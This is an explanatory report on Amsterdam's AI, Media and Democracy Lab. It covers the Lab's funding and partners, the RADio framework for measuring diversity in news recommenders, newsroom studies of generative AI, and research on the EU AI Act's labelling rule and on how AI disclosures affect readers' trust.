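# The AI, Media and Democracy Lab in Amsterdam

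## What is the Lab, who runs it and who pays for it?

The AI, Media and Democracy Lab is a research group in Amsterdam that studies how artificial intelligence affects the news media's role in democracy. Three public institutions run it: the University of Amsterdam, which leads the project; the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA in Dutch); and CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. Its main funder is NWO, the Dutch Research Council. Lawyers, communication scholars, designers and computer scientists work there together, and they often shorten its name to AIM4DEM or AIMD.

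When the Lab began, CWI (2021) listed several uses of AI in the news: tools that help journalists produce stories, software that writes stories by itself, audience profiling that informs editorial decisions, and news recommenders, which select and rank articles for each reader. Since late 2022, the big addition has been generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. ChatGPT is the best-known example.

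The Lab's researchers want to know how all of these affect "the democratic function of the media". The founders used that phrase in 2021 and 2022 without formally defining it, but their plans make its meaning fairly clear. *Overview of the Netherlands AI, Media and Democracy Lab*, an extended abstract by Robu, Ooms and colleagues, mentions informing and engaging citizens, keeping the public sphere resilient, and covering a diverse set of voices and viewpoints. Natali Helberger, the law professor who co-founded the Lab, has since described the idea in more structural terms. Her abstract for a talk in the Social Science Research Council's *AI Hype Working Group* (2025) ties the resilience of a democracy to the health of its media. It also cites the WRR, a council that advises the Dutch government, which describes the media as providing the "infrastructures of the public space". If that is right,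 newspapers matter even to people who don't read them.

When the University of Amsterdam announced the Lab's grant in 2022, it said the Lab would stimulate AI applications that strengthen this democratic function and would develop ethical and legal frameworks for using AI responsibly. So the Lab's members assume that newsrooms will use AI and that some uses can benefit democracy. They build and test such uses and help write the rules for them.

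The NL AIC, the Dutch AI coalition that backed the Lab early on, wanted the laws then being developed in Brussels and The Hague to reflect the democratic role of the media. The most important is the EU AI Act of 2024, which sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, requires openness about some others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves the rest largely alone. It also distinguishes the provider, the company that develops an AI system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it, which may be a newspaper. One of its transparency rules has covered AI-generated text that informs the public since 2 August 2026, but it does not ban newsrooms from using AI, as the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains.

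### From launch to grant

Researchers from the three institutions launched the Lab on 22 February 2021, before it received its funding, together with media partners, civil-society partners and the city of Amsterdam. They first planned to focus on news recommenders and ways to measure whether these give readers a diverse picture. They also wanted to study the role chatbots might play in providing news, and to build a dashboard showing how political parties target particular voters with online advertisements before elections.

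Five months later, in July 2021, the coalition gave the Lab the status of an ELSA lab. ELSA stands for ethical, legal and societal aspects, and an ELSA lab is a Dutch research format in which scholars study those aspects of AI with companies, government bodies, civil-society groups and citizens. The coalition had introduced the idea only at the end of 2019, and the Lab was among the first six to get the status, according to the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *AI, Media & Democracy Lab receives ELSA Lab status* (2021). The status certified the Lab's quality and fit with the coalition's goals. The research money came from a competition run by NWO and the coalition.

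In January 2022 an independent NWO committee approved five projects in that competition, worth almost 11 million euros in total. The Lab, with Helberger as the applicant, received 2.1 million. When the University of Amsterdam and CWI announced the grant, they did not say how the three institutions would divide it. The other four projects work on defence, public safety, sustainable food, and health care in the north of the Netherlands.

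Five Dutch ministries initiated the NWO call, according to the NL AIC: Economic Affairs and Climate, Defence, Justice and Security, the Interior, and Education, Culture and Science. The University of Amsterdam also lists two of them, the Interior and Education, as partners of the Lab. The call required the research to support technology that safeguards public values and constitutional rights and can count on public support. The ministries were therefore paying for both innovation and criticism of it, which helps to explain the Lab's double aim.

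The Lab held its official opening on 14 September 2022 at Amsterdam's Eye Film Museum. It had already existed for a year and a half, which is why some descriptions put its start in 2021 and others in 2022.

Sources also give different end dates for the grant. *AI, Media & Democracy Lab*, a collection page in CWI's publication repository, gives the project's dates as July 2022 to June 2027. The Center for Politics and Communication's *AI, Media & Democracy Lab (ELSA Lab)* gives them as 1 November 2022 to 31 October 2027. The second page gives exact days and comes from a research centre that one of the Lab's directors founded, but that doesn't establish which dates are correct. Both periods last five years, and as of December 2026 the Lab has between seven and eleven months of this funding left.

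### Who does what

The University of Amsterdam contributes the Lab's expertise in law and communication science. Its information lawyers work out which legal and ethical rules apply to AI in the media and how newsrooms could design tools with those rules in mind from the start. Its communication scholars study how AI changes what people learn from the news and how they relate to it, both as individuals and as a public.

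The HvA does the applied work. Its Responsible IT group develops the tools that the Lab tests, gathers data from the people who try them and analyses their experience. A second group, Creative Media for Social Change, studies how journalists make news and how AI changes that process. Researchers at another applied university, in Utrecht, contribute projects on AI in journalism.

Three computer science groups take part from CWI, with rather different interests:

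- Distributed and Interactive Systems studies how people experience media, partly through bodily signals. In one project Simone Ooms and colleagues added heat and vibration to news videos to see how this changed the way viewers felt about them.
- Human-Centered Data Analytics works on the quality of information and on measures of fairness and diversity. Its starting point is a conflict inside news organisations: software that learns from clicks tends to drift towards clickbait, while editors also care about objectivity and a range of views.
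- Intelligent and Autonomous Systems builds mathematical models of disinformation. The researchers treat a social network as a web of people and automated accounts that influence one another, look for the conditions under which a false story spreads in a cascade, and use game theory to search for ways to stop it.

The Lab's outside media partners include the large newspaper publisher DPG Media, the commercial broadcaster RTL, the Dutch public broadcaster NPO, the BBC and the AI lab of the Bavarian public broadcaster. Its public-sector partners are the city of Amsterdam, the Interior Ministry, the national library, the broadcasting archive Sound and Vision, and the Dutch Media Authority, which regulates broadcasters.

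Journalists and media organisations that partner with the Lab first tell the researchers where they struggle with AI. The two sides then develop prototypes, guidelines and methods of legal and ethical assessment together. According to CWI, Nanda Piersma, who works there and at the HvA, said at the opening in 2022 that the Lab would bring AI into the field step by step, "by discussing, modelling, building, testing, and finally implementing". Partners also comment on the research agenda. At the first annual community meeting, on 7 November 2023, the researchers presented their work and asked partners what was pressing in their own organisations. Ooms showed how she turns CWI's technical research into plain portfolios that the Lab can use in focus groups with partners who are not engineers.

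In *The 2026 Stevin Prize*, an interview by Vețeleanu (2026), Claes de Vreese, who directs the Lab with Helberger, cited work with DPG Media, the Interior Ministry and BENEDMO, a hub for research on disinformation, as examples of what the Lab's partnerships produce. He counts it as impact when partners put results into practice or come back to learn more. That is a reasonable test, but it depends heavily on the partners' goodwill. The arrangement also has an obvious hazard, because the Lab studies the same companies and public bodies that it works with. In *Co-creating research at The AI, media, and democracy lab*, Lab members Cools, Helberger and de Vreese (2025) reflect on the role of academics who collaborate with media partners.

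### The people

Helberger is a distinguished university professor at the University of Amsterdam and sits on the executive board of its Institute for Information Law. She studies how AI and algorithmic decision systems change society and what that means for law and governance, according to the Public Tech Media Lab's *WG AI Hype*. De Vreese is a professor of political communication who also holds a chair in AI and society. He came to Amsterdam from Copenhagen as an exchange student in 1996, expecting to become a journalist, and wrote his doctoral thesis on television news. NWO gave him the Stevin Prize in 2026.

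Piersma works on responsible IT, and in 2022 she was also scientific director of the HvA's centre for applied AI. Pablo Cesar leads the Distributed and Interactive Systems group at CWI and is professor of human-centred multimedia systems at Delft University of Technology. At CWI, Laura Hollink and Davide Ceolin work on data and the quality of information, and Han La Poutré and Valentin Robu work on networks and autonomous systems. The HvA's team includes Marcio Fuckner and Pascal Wiggers.

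The Amsterdam communication researchers include Teresa Weikmann, Nicolas Mattis, Sophie Morosoli and Zilin Lin, and the lawyers include Max van Drunen and Laurens Naudts. Most of these six also co-wrote *Generative AI and Democracy* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026), a thirteen-author study for the Council of Europe.

Helberger and de Vreese also lead AlgoSoc (Public Values in the Algorithmic Society), which is easily confused with the Lab. AlgoSoc is a national research programme running from 2022 to 2032, according to the Center for Politics and Communication's *dr. Claes Holger de Vreese*. It covers justice and health as well as the media, while the Lab has a five-year grant, covers only the media and focuses on partnerships. De Vreese told Vețeleanu that AlgoSoc has its impact mainly by training a new generation of researchers.

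The Lab's work overlaps with the media part of AlgoSoc, which Helberger leads. For example, AlgoSoc's *Generative AI in the media* is a doctoral project on how European law shapes the use of generative AI in the media sector. The subject would suit the Lab, but the project belongs to AlgoSoc and runs until 2030, well past the end of the Lab's grant. A paper with Helberger's or de Vreese's name on it may therefore come from either programme, or from neither. The affiliation or grant number usually shows which, and the Lab's grant number is NWA.1332.20.009.

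### Tuesdays, and the turn to generative AI

The Lab's members belong to their own departments and meet every Tuesday at the Institute for Advanced Study, the University of Amsterdam's centre for interdisciplinary research. Helberger and de Vreese spend the day there with the Lab's researchers and with visitors from the media, government and technology companies. Demand for desks grew so much that they had to keep a list of who could come. The Lab and the institute have also organised a series of meetings, "Meet New Methods", about ways to study new algorithmic technologies in their social context.

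OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eleven weeks after the party at the film museum, and the Lab's public programme quickly turned to generative AI. In 2023 the Lab ran a discussion series on the subject, "The Impact We Generate", with sessions on law, disinformation and news media. It also held a workshop on regulating generative AI with AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research organisation, and made recommendations for the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. CWI's *One year of AI, Media and Democracy Lab* describes both.

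In October 2026, de Vreese said that generative AI had "forced a complete pivot". He and his colleagues had begun writing the proposals for the Lab and AlgoSoc years earlier, when people mostly talked about algorithms and automated decision-making. But he said the underlying questions were still how to protect public values, how to support the media's democratic function as technology changes society, and how to keep that change under control through regulation.

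This is a director's account, given to his own programme's website, and the earlier plans support it only in part. Chatbots and automatic story-writing were already on the Lab's list in February 2021, so generative AI was not an entirely new interest. Some parts of the Lab also took it up faster than others. In 2023 or later, Robu and colleagues described CWI's share of the work, covering bodily responses to news, measures for recommenders and the spread of disinformation, without mentioning generative AI. The shift is clearer at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA), whose *AI and Media* now introduces the whole project with the rise of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

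## How does the Lab think newsrooms should use AI?

The Lab's researchers want newsrooms to decide what they are trying to do for their readers as citizens before choosing an AI tool, and then to check whether the tool helps them do it. Helberger and her co-authors made the general argument in a 2022 editorial, *Towards a Normative Perspective on Journalistic AI*. They wrote that almost everyone agrees AI in journalism should be "responsible", but that defining the word requires a view of which values the AI should serve.

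The most detailed attempt to supply one is Sanne Vrijenhoek's doctoral thesis, *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (2026), which she wrote within the Lab and the Institute for Information Law.

### What makes a list of articles diverse?

Most recommenders try to predict what a reader will click on, so they tend to offer more of what that reader has clicked on before. Engineers have known for over twenty years that this gets monotonous, and they measure diversity to guard against it. The usual measure is intra-list distance, the average dissimilarity of the articles in a list:

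diversity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j)

Here n is the number of articles, d(i, j) is the distance between articles i and j, and the sum covers every pair once. If three articles have pairwise distances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the list scores 0.6.

The result depends on d, which the formula doesn't define. Developers often compare the words that two articles use. By that measure, a football report, a lasagne recipe and a story about a celebrity divorce make a very diverse list, while two articles on the same pension reform, one from the minister's side and one from the unions', look nearly identical. The formula also doesn't account for what else the newsroom published that day or what the reader already knows, and it has no target value, so a higher score always looks better. When Vrijenhoek and her co-authors ran it on four modern recommenders, they all scored between 0.98 and 0.99.

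Vrijenhoek replaces this with normative diversity, under which a list is diverse if it informs readers and helps them play their part in a democracy. That part depends on the theory of democracy, and she takes four theories from earlier work by Helberger. In the liberal model, citizens know best what they need, so a recommender should help them follow their own interests, even trivial ones such as cat videos. In the participatory model, citizens should contribute to the common good, so everyone should hear about the main issues in a form they can follow. In the deliberative model, democracy works through reasoned argument, so a recommender should give competing views equal space and favour a calm tone. Critical theorists object that calm, civil debate hides inequalities of power, and they want a recommender to promote marginalised voices, including angry ones.

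From these theories Vrijenhoek and her colleagues derived five measures. Each score is a distance from some reference, so "low" means close to it.

- Calibration compares the list with what the reader has read before, in topic and separately in difficulty. The liberal model wants both low. The participatory model wants the difficulty to suit the reader but the topics to stray from old habits, so it wants a low score on difficulty and a high one on topic.
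- Fragmentation compares the lists of different readers, counting the news events in each. It can be high in the liberal model. The participatory and deliberative models want it low, because people can't discuss events that only some of them have heard about.
- Activation compares how emotional the recommended articles are with everything on offer. The critical model wants it high, the participatory model in the middle and the deliberative model low.
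- Representation concerns which political viewpoints appear. All the models that use it want a low distance, but from different targets: viewpoints in proportion to their weight in society (participatory), in equal shares (deliberative), or in inverse proportion, with most room for the least heard (critical).
- Alternative voices concerns who is speaking or appearing, and specifically whether people from minority groups do. The critical model wants a high value and the participatory model a medium one. The other two set no target.

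Vrijenhoek doesn't rank the four theories and leaves each media organisation to choose, since it can't satisfy them all at once. This respects editorial independence, but it also makes the framework fairly easy to satisfy. She notes that most existing recommenders already fit the liberal model by accident, so a publisher that only optimises for clicks could adopt that model, change nothing and call its feed diverse. She compares this danger to that of companies adopting ethical principles just to tick a box. She answers that a publisher using the measures has to write down what it counts and what it compares, which outsiders can then criticise.

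### How RADio works

The RADio method turns the five ideas into numbers. For each measure, the newsroom decides which feature of the articles to count, which reference set to compare the list with, and whether the distance between them should be high or low. RADio can also give more weight to articles near the top of the list, since readers are more likely to see them. The first article then counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3, and so on.

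If half of the political articles on a news site focus on the government and half on the opposition, the reference shares are both 0.5. A recommender shows three of the articles in the order government, government, opposition. Their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to 11/6. The two government articles have a combined weight of 3/2, so the weighted shares are about 0.82 for the government and 0.18 for the opposition.

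RADio compares the two sets of shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This uses entropy, H, a measure of how evenly shares are spread: H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 for an even split between two categories and 0 if one category has everything. If P stands for the reference shares, Q for the recommended shares and M for the average of the two, then

score = √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

A score of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the two sets have no category in common. In the example, M is about 0.66 and 0.34, and the three entropies are 0.926, 1 and 0.684. The expression under the root is 0.084, so the score is 0.29.

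Now the recommender moves the opposition article to the top. The weighted shares become 0.45 and 0.55, and the score falls to 0.04. A deliberative editor would much prefer this list, although it contains the same three articles. Without the weights, both orders would score 0.14.

The score measures distance but not direction, so a list that favoured the opposition as strongly as the first one favoured the government would also get 0.29. This matters most for theories under which a high score is better, because a list can score high on alternative voices by leaving minorities out. Editors therefore have to look at the shares as well as the score. Another weakness, according to Vrijenhoek, is that the method treats all categories as equally different, so two left-wing parties are as far apart as the far left and the far right.

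She and her co-authors tried RADio on MIND, a Microsoft dataset of a million people's clicks on MSN News in autumn 2019. The four modern recommenders stayed closer to readers' past topics (0.57 to 0.58) than a list of the most popular articles (0.65) or a random list (0.66). This result is believable because the topic labels came with the data.

The measures that matter more for democracy used much cruder proxies. For alternative voices, the software counted a person as a minority voice if it could not link the name to a Wikipedia page, so it would count an unknown white passer-by but not a famous black politician. The authors call their processing an imperfect approximation and had no correct answers to check it against, so the scores for alternative voices show little more than that the calculation runs.

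### What happened when newsrooms tried it

Between December 2022 and March 2023, Vrijenhoek and colleagues interviewed twelve people at three Dutch public organisations: six at a broadcaster, two at a news organisation and four at a library. They also asked each person to act as a recommender and think aloud while choosing a diverse set of five items from fifteen. The answers covered some 35 features, from topic and language to a speaker's age or religion. People at the broadcaster wanted viewers to recognise themselves in the programmes and also to meet people unlike themselves, two aims that require opposite recommendations. Some interviewees wanted less variety in certain features, such as quality. Eleven of the twelve were white and nine were men, so the list of features may well have gaps. Still, the study supports the thesis's main claim that no single definition of diversity will suit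 every newsroom, even within one small country's public sector.

The harder test was at Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid already very experienced with recommenders. Earlier research there had found that personalisation raised the click-through rate by 80%, and that around the 2022 election, readers with personalised recommendations read somewhat more soft news than those who saw only the editors' selection. Vrijenhoek, Helberger, Hollink and de Vreese held four two-hour workshops at the paper, each with seven to ten people from its editorial, technical, business and strategy teams. The participants set goals for their recommenders and designed measures for those goals. The researchers built the measures with the paper's public data and brought the results back for criticism.

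The staff wanted each block of recommendations to reflect the newspaper's mix of topics, with hard news at the top of the page and some surprises. They also wanted niche stories to reach interested readers. One participant said bias was fine as long as the newsroom chose it, and another said giving parties equal time was not the newspaper's job. The staff described "giving a voice to the little guy" as part of their mission, but they had no measure of whose voices appeared. Given the choice, this commercial newsroom adopted the parts of the framework closest to its existing habits and dropped the most political ones. Vrijenhoek similarly concludes that a recommender that follows editors' values won't necessarily benefit society.

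The last session exposed several problems. The participants had defined newsworthiness as the share of hard news, but when they saw the graph they decided this was wrong, because what counts as newsworthy changes by the day. Drones, they said, had been a niche subject until some appeared over Copenhagen. Somebody would have to keep a list of important topics up to date, and one participant was sure that nobody at Ekstra Bladet would. The group suggested using AI for this, but they would then lose the clear explanations they had asked for. They mostly read the graphs correctly but doubted their ability to, and they didn't know what they would do about a bad score. The project ended with prototypes and a list of further work, still some way from a measure in daily use.

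Several participants spoke to colleagues from the other departments for the first time at the workshops. *The Impact of Knowledge Silos on Responsible AI Practices in Journalism* (Dodds, Vandendaele and colleagues, including Helberger, 2024) treats this separation as an obstacle to responsible AI in its own right. Van Es and Nguyen, in a study that was not the Lab's, found similar evidence at DPG Media, one of the Lab's partners. They held separate workshops with the company's journalists and developers, and found that the developers had nothing against journalistic values but were pushed towards business goals by pressure inside the company.

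### Missing data and missing readers

Even a willing newsroom would struggle to find suitable software. News organisations train recommenders on their own readers' clicks, but they usually take the algorithms from published research, and researchers depend on a few public datasets. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) looked at 171 papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender. The MIND dataset appeared in 98 of them (57%), and the next most popular dataset, from a Norwegian local newspaper, appeared in 31.

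Only about 30% of the articles in MIND are news; the rest cover sport, food, lifestyle and similar topics. None of the four main datasets labels the viewpoints in its articles, and none covers a national election. MIND and the Norwegian dataset contain links instead of full articles, and by May 2025 the links no longer worked. Researchers can easily use these datasets to predict clicks, but have very little data for training a recommender to balance opinions.

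Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek want governments to support several datasets rather than one better one, because parties and social groups differ between countries and change over time. They see public broadcasters as the natural suppliers, and add that this would make newsrooms less dependent on a large technology company. They acknowledge that checking whether a recommender serves minorities well requires sensitive data about what minorities read.

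The largest gap is in the evidence about readers. According to the thesis, nobody knows yet how effectively the measures would change what people choose and read. In an experiment it cites, Nicolas Mattis and colleagues varied the presence of alternative voices and found at best small effects on support for things like tolerance and political participation. They also had trouble deciding what should count as an alternative voice, so the result doesn't settle much.

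Readers had no part in designing the measures either. Vrijenhoek defends starting with editors, who are trained to balance the news, and cites studies in which readers could hardly tell diversified lists from ordinary ones and rarely used the controls they had. This defence is reasonable, but the Ekstra Bladet staff weren't comfortable with the measures.

She lists other limits. The thesis assumes Western European ideas about the press and public media. A recommender can't be more diverse than the articles a newsroom produces. RADio only evaluates lists after they are built, and using it as a target could backfire. For instance, software that tried to mirror parliament might put the largest party first every time.

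### Generative AI in the newsroom

Generative AI can help write articles, unlike a recommender, which works on finished ones. The Lab's members have studied generative AI largely through interviews, and some of this research formally belongs to other parts of the university. Hannes Cools, a communication researcher, has done much of it.

For *Uses of Generative AI in the Newsroom*, Cools and Diakopoulos interviewed fifteen journalists who described themselves as early adopters. Eight worked at the Danish publisher Berlingske Media, four at the Dutch public broadcaster NOS and three at the newspaper NRC. Cools was affiliated with the Amsterdam School of Communication Research, and Diakopoulos is at Northwestern University. They counted sixteen uses, most in producing and distributing news and fewer in gathering or verifying it. The journalists liked the efficiency and the help with data, but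 worried about accuracy, credibility and algorithmic bias.

The journalists in Cools and Diakopoulos's study decided what to use the tools for largely by intuition. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants newsrooms to state their values first, and it resembles the trouble Ekstra Bladet's staff had in defining newsworthiness. Cools and Diakopoulos recommend training and continuous checks on how newsrooms use the tools. Their sample was small, with an average age of just under 30, and they chose people who were already experimenting. They submitted the article in December 2023, so it describes the first year of ChatGPT and much weaker tools than journalists have now.

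A later study, *From Automation to Transformation with AI-Tools* (2025), looks at the organisation rather than individual journalists. Cools and de Vreese interviewed fourteen people from various departments at Berlingske Media's four titles about how the company could introduce AI responsibly. In *Breaking the News* (2025), Mattis and de Vreese point out that generative AI changes how journalists work, and therefore how well journalism can counter disinformation. Most discussion of generative AI and disinformation instead concerns the people who use it to produce falsehoods.

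The closest evidence on newsroom guidelines comes from outside the Lab. For *On Controlled Change*, Dodds, Yeung and colleagues interviewed thirteen editors and innovation managers at Dutch newsrooms. *On controlled change* (2026), the journal version, describes guidelines that newsrooms adapt as they go and that tie the use of AI to existing codes of ethics. Newsrooms also experiment to find out whether they need a tool, and examine what it can and can't do. The researchers see this as a way for journalists to keep their professional authority. This is encouraging, but editors and innovation managers are the people most likely to write such rules, and reporters might describe them differently.

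The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, notes in its survey of British journalists that interviews can't show how common any of this is. Press Gazette, a trade publication, reports that 44% of the survey's respondents said their publication had guidelines on human oversight of AI output, 42% said it had rules on labelling AI content, and only 32% said their employer offered training in AI.

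## What do readers want to know about AI in the news, and what do labels do?

Since August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required deployers, such as newsrooms that use AI, to disclose when AI generated or manipulated a text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A large exception covers texts that have gone through human review or editorial control and for which a person or company holds editorial responsibility.

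In *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, the courts, public health and any scientific or cultural development that people may want to debate. It interprets the exception more strictly. A reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, so correcting the spelling doesn't count. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, can actually approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.

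Suppose a newspaper uses AI to draft a report on the city budget. An editor who knows local politics checks the figures, corrects a misleading sentence and approves the story, and the newspaper is legally responsible for it. The newspaper can then publish the story without a label, even if AI wrote nearly every word. It would lose this exception to the labelling rule if AI made material changes after the editor signed off, according to *EU AI Act update*, a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

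If the newspaper also lets software turn every council decision into a short article and publish it automatically, it must label those articles. It is as responsible for them as for the budget story, but the exception also requires review, and nobody has reviewed them.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty falls on the company, not the individual journalist. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exception means. The exception covers only text, so a newspaper must disclose a deepfake image even if an editor approved it.

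### The argument over the exception

Four of the Lab's researchers criticised the exception almost two years before it took effect. In *AI-generated journalism*, Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024) argued that readers have an interest in knowing who wrote an article, whether or not it is accurate. People trust some journalists more than others, and they may trust AI more or less than a human. An editor who checks the facts doesn't change who wrote the article. The researchers would therefore exempt a text from labelling only if a journalist had changed it so much that it no longer counted as AI-generated. Paraphrasing wouldn't be enough, but an article wouldn't need a label if the journalist had used AI only for research.

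The Commission has since accepted a thorough review without any rewriting, but it rejects the interpretation that worried the researchers most, that nearly everything a newsroom publishes is under editorial control.

Piasecki and his co-authors also asked what the rule is for. Knowing that AI wrote an article does little to help readers judge its reliability. The rule also does little to help readers exercise their rights, because they have few relevant ones. They can complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act, but they can't object to AI-written news as such. The remaining justification is a moral right to know, which would apply equally to articles that an editor has checked.

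Defenders of the exception can reply that the rule is mainly meant to prevent deception. An editor who has examined the text and answers for it gives readers some protection, as with copy from a junior reporter or a news agency. They can also appeal to press freedom. Cools, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) note in *Transparency is More Than a Label* that legal duties of transparency can conflict with the independence of the media, and that the exception leaves the decision to news organisations.

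This is a good reason for the state not to interfere with edited articles, but not for editors to stay silent about the use of AI. Readers can't see whether a review took place. Labels on some articles may also mislead them about the rest. In *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations*, El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues (2024) mention the "implied truth effect", in which people assume unlabelled content is factual. By the same logic, readers who see labels on automatic articles may assume that humans wrote all the others.

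### What the Dutch survey found

Piasecki and colleagues ran an experiment with 227 of the 1,448 people in a Dutch survey. Each person saw a headline about either a private donation to the national museum or a rise in immigration, with the article labelled as written by either a human journalist or AI. Participants then rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

About 60% of respondents agreed that they would feel manipulated if AI had written their news and nobody had told them, and 21.5% disagreed. The four groups didn't differ significantly on this (p = 0.17), so neither the topic nor the label seems to have mattered much.

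The groups didn't differ in their wish for control either. On a scale from 1 to 7, the most popular options were filtering out news from the source and reporting the article, which both averaged 3.85, followed by complaining to the news organisation at 3.74. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average participant leaned slightly against all seven forms of control. The researchers treat 3 as the midpoint and therefore call the scores for filtering and reporting moderately high. Still, a sizeable minority wanted more than a label; 38% wanted to be able to complain, and 30% wanted more information about how the news was made.

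The result on manipulation is stronger, but it doesn't quite show that people object to the exception. The statement described news "written by AI instead of a human journalist" and didn't mention an editor, so people might feel differently about an AI draft that somebody had checked. Participants also saw only headlines. The test statistics imply that the analysis used 207 answers, not 227.

According to the paper's appendix, among people who saw the immigration headline, those shown the AI label trusted both the source and the information significantly less than those shown the human label. There was no such difference for the museum headline.

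### What 21 citizens asked for

In June 2024 the researchers held three focus groups in Amsterdam, each with seven Dutch citizens, and reported on them in two papers. *Understanding AI Disclosure Needs for News Production and Journalism* (Puttur Venkatraj, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025), which was funded by the Lab's grant, concentrates on the design of labels. The later paper, by Cools and colleagues, is about information needs and trust, and reports no funding. Because both papers describe the same 21 people, the second can't confirm the first.

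The researchers chose the Netherlands partly because AlgoSoc's AI Opinion Monitor had found that Dutch people have very little trust in automated systems to select their news. Yet the Dutch trust their news organisations more than people in many other Western countries trust theirs. Cools and colleagues cite a trust figure of around 80% for the public broadcaster NPO.

Participants first wrote down three worries about AI-generated content and ranked them as a group. They then discussed AI-generated stories from websites that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had flagged. One story claimed that Ukraine's president had bought a yacht with American aid, and another was about volleyball.

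Everyone wanted clear labels, and many also wanted to know where the AI got its information. One participant doubted that this was possible, since a text might draw on a thousand articles. Opinions varied more on the form, with some wanting an icon and others a watermark or a pop-up. Several wanted the label at the top of the article or in a contrasting colour. One suggested separate labels for articles that AI had fully generated, partially generated or only checked.

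Participants cared more about labels on political news than on sport. Some thought that using AI to polish a text needed no label, and they disagreed about translation. They also wanted a human to check AI output, and some asked for an official seal of approval. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), the EU now has a common icon that newspapers can use under a voluntary code of practice. But the icon only shows that AI was used, not that readers can rely on the result, which is what the participants wanted to know.

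Some doubted that labels would work. Small icons are easy to miss, and one person thought an icon might scare readers away from an article. Another said that finding something similar at a source they trusted would destroy that trust.

Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues acknowledge that the opening question about worries may have made the discussion more negative. The examples probably did too, because they came from dubious websites rather than from a Dutch newspaper that had used AI carefully. The sessions are good evidence of the range of things people want to know, but they provide little evidence of how common each wish is.

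### When a label lowers trust

Readers want news outlets to disclose their use of AI, but they often trust an article less when it includes that disclosure. Researchers call this the transparency dilemma. In one experiment, Morosoli, de Vreese, Helberger and others found that people considered news headlines with images less credible when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether or not the topic was political. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes this and similar studies. In one, readers took "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved, and in another, a list of sources reduced the loss of trust.

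This suggests that a fuller explanation might solve the problem. Prajod and her co-authors tested this in a laboratory. The co-authors include Lab members Cools and Cesar, but the paper doesn't list the Lab as an affiliation or funder. The researchers recruited 40 people on a research campus, and each read twelve short articles, half political and half about lifestyle, over three sessions. ChatGPT had either lightly edited the articles (low AI involvement) or largely written them from a source (high involvement).

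Nobody saw a disclosure in the first session. The other two sessions had disclosures, one on articles with low AI involvement and the other on articles with high involvement. In both, one group saw a single line, for example that an AI tool had largely generated the article. The other group saw several sentences, with a list of what the AI had done, a statement that a human had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors.

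Participants rated each article for fairness, lack of bias and accuracy, which gave a trust score between 3 and 15. They could also spend a token to see an article's source, and after each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| Average result | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
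| Trust in the outlet | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Only the detailed disclosures lowered trust, and only for lifestyle articles. Trust in those articles was significantly lower with detailed disclosures than with no disclosure (z = 2.27, adjusted p = 0.023) or a one-line disclosure (z = 2.83, adjusted p = 0.040). The larger z should have the smaller p-value, so the paper probably contains an error here. The drop in subscriptions with detailed disclosures just missed significance overall (p = 0.059). It was significant when the disclosures described high AI involvement, with only 22% willing to subscribe (p = 0.046).

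People checked sources more often with either kind of disclosure, and the increase was clearest for political articles with a detailed disclosure. In interviews, they mentioned curiosity about the topic more often than trust, so checking sources doesn't necessarily indicate distrust.

At the end, everyone saw both versions. Of the 34 people in the final analysis, 22 preferred the detailed disclosure, 11 preferred the one-line version and one said it depended on how much AI had done. People liked the detailed version because it was open and gave an address for reporting errors, though some compared it to a cookie notice that nobody reads.

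Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organisations could favour short disclosures, but the evidence for this is thin. Going by the percentages, 18 people saw the detailed version, so the 22% who would subscribe were four people. The session without disclosures always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference from the later sessions. Most participants were between 25 and 34, and all had used AI tools before. The detailed disclosures also told readers more about what the AI had done, which may have put people off more than the extra reading did.

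The researchers excluded six of the original 40 people because they hadn't noticed or read at least one disclosure, even though the instructions told them to. Ordinary readers get no such instructions and will probably miss many more.

Lower trust also isn't obviously a bad result. A reader who becomes more careful after learning that AI wrote most of an article may have understood the label correctly. Whether a label does harm depends on how reliable the article is, and the experiment didn't test that. But lost subscriptions cost a publisher money whether or not the article is reliable, and the AI Act lets it avoid them by having an editor review the text and leaving out the label.

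### Labels that readers can open

Work on better labels began before the AI Act was final. In December 2023 and January 2024, El Ali and colleagues held two workshops on the draft of what is now Article 50. They asked 16 researchers, designers and engineers to write questions on flip charts headed who, what, when, where, why and how. The participants produced 155 questions, and the organisers kept 149. Some were practical, such as where to put a label, and one was "Who cares?" Most participants were young academics, and the workshops weren't meant to produce answers. Researchers have since studied several of the questions.

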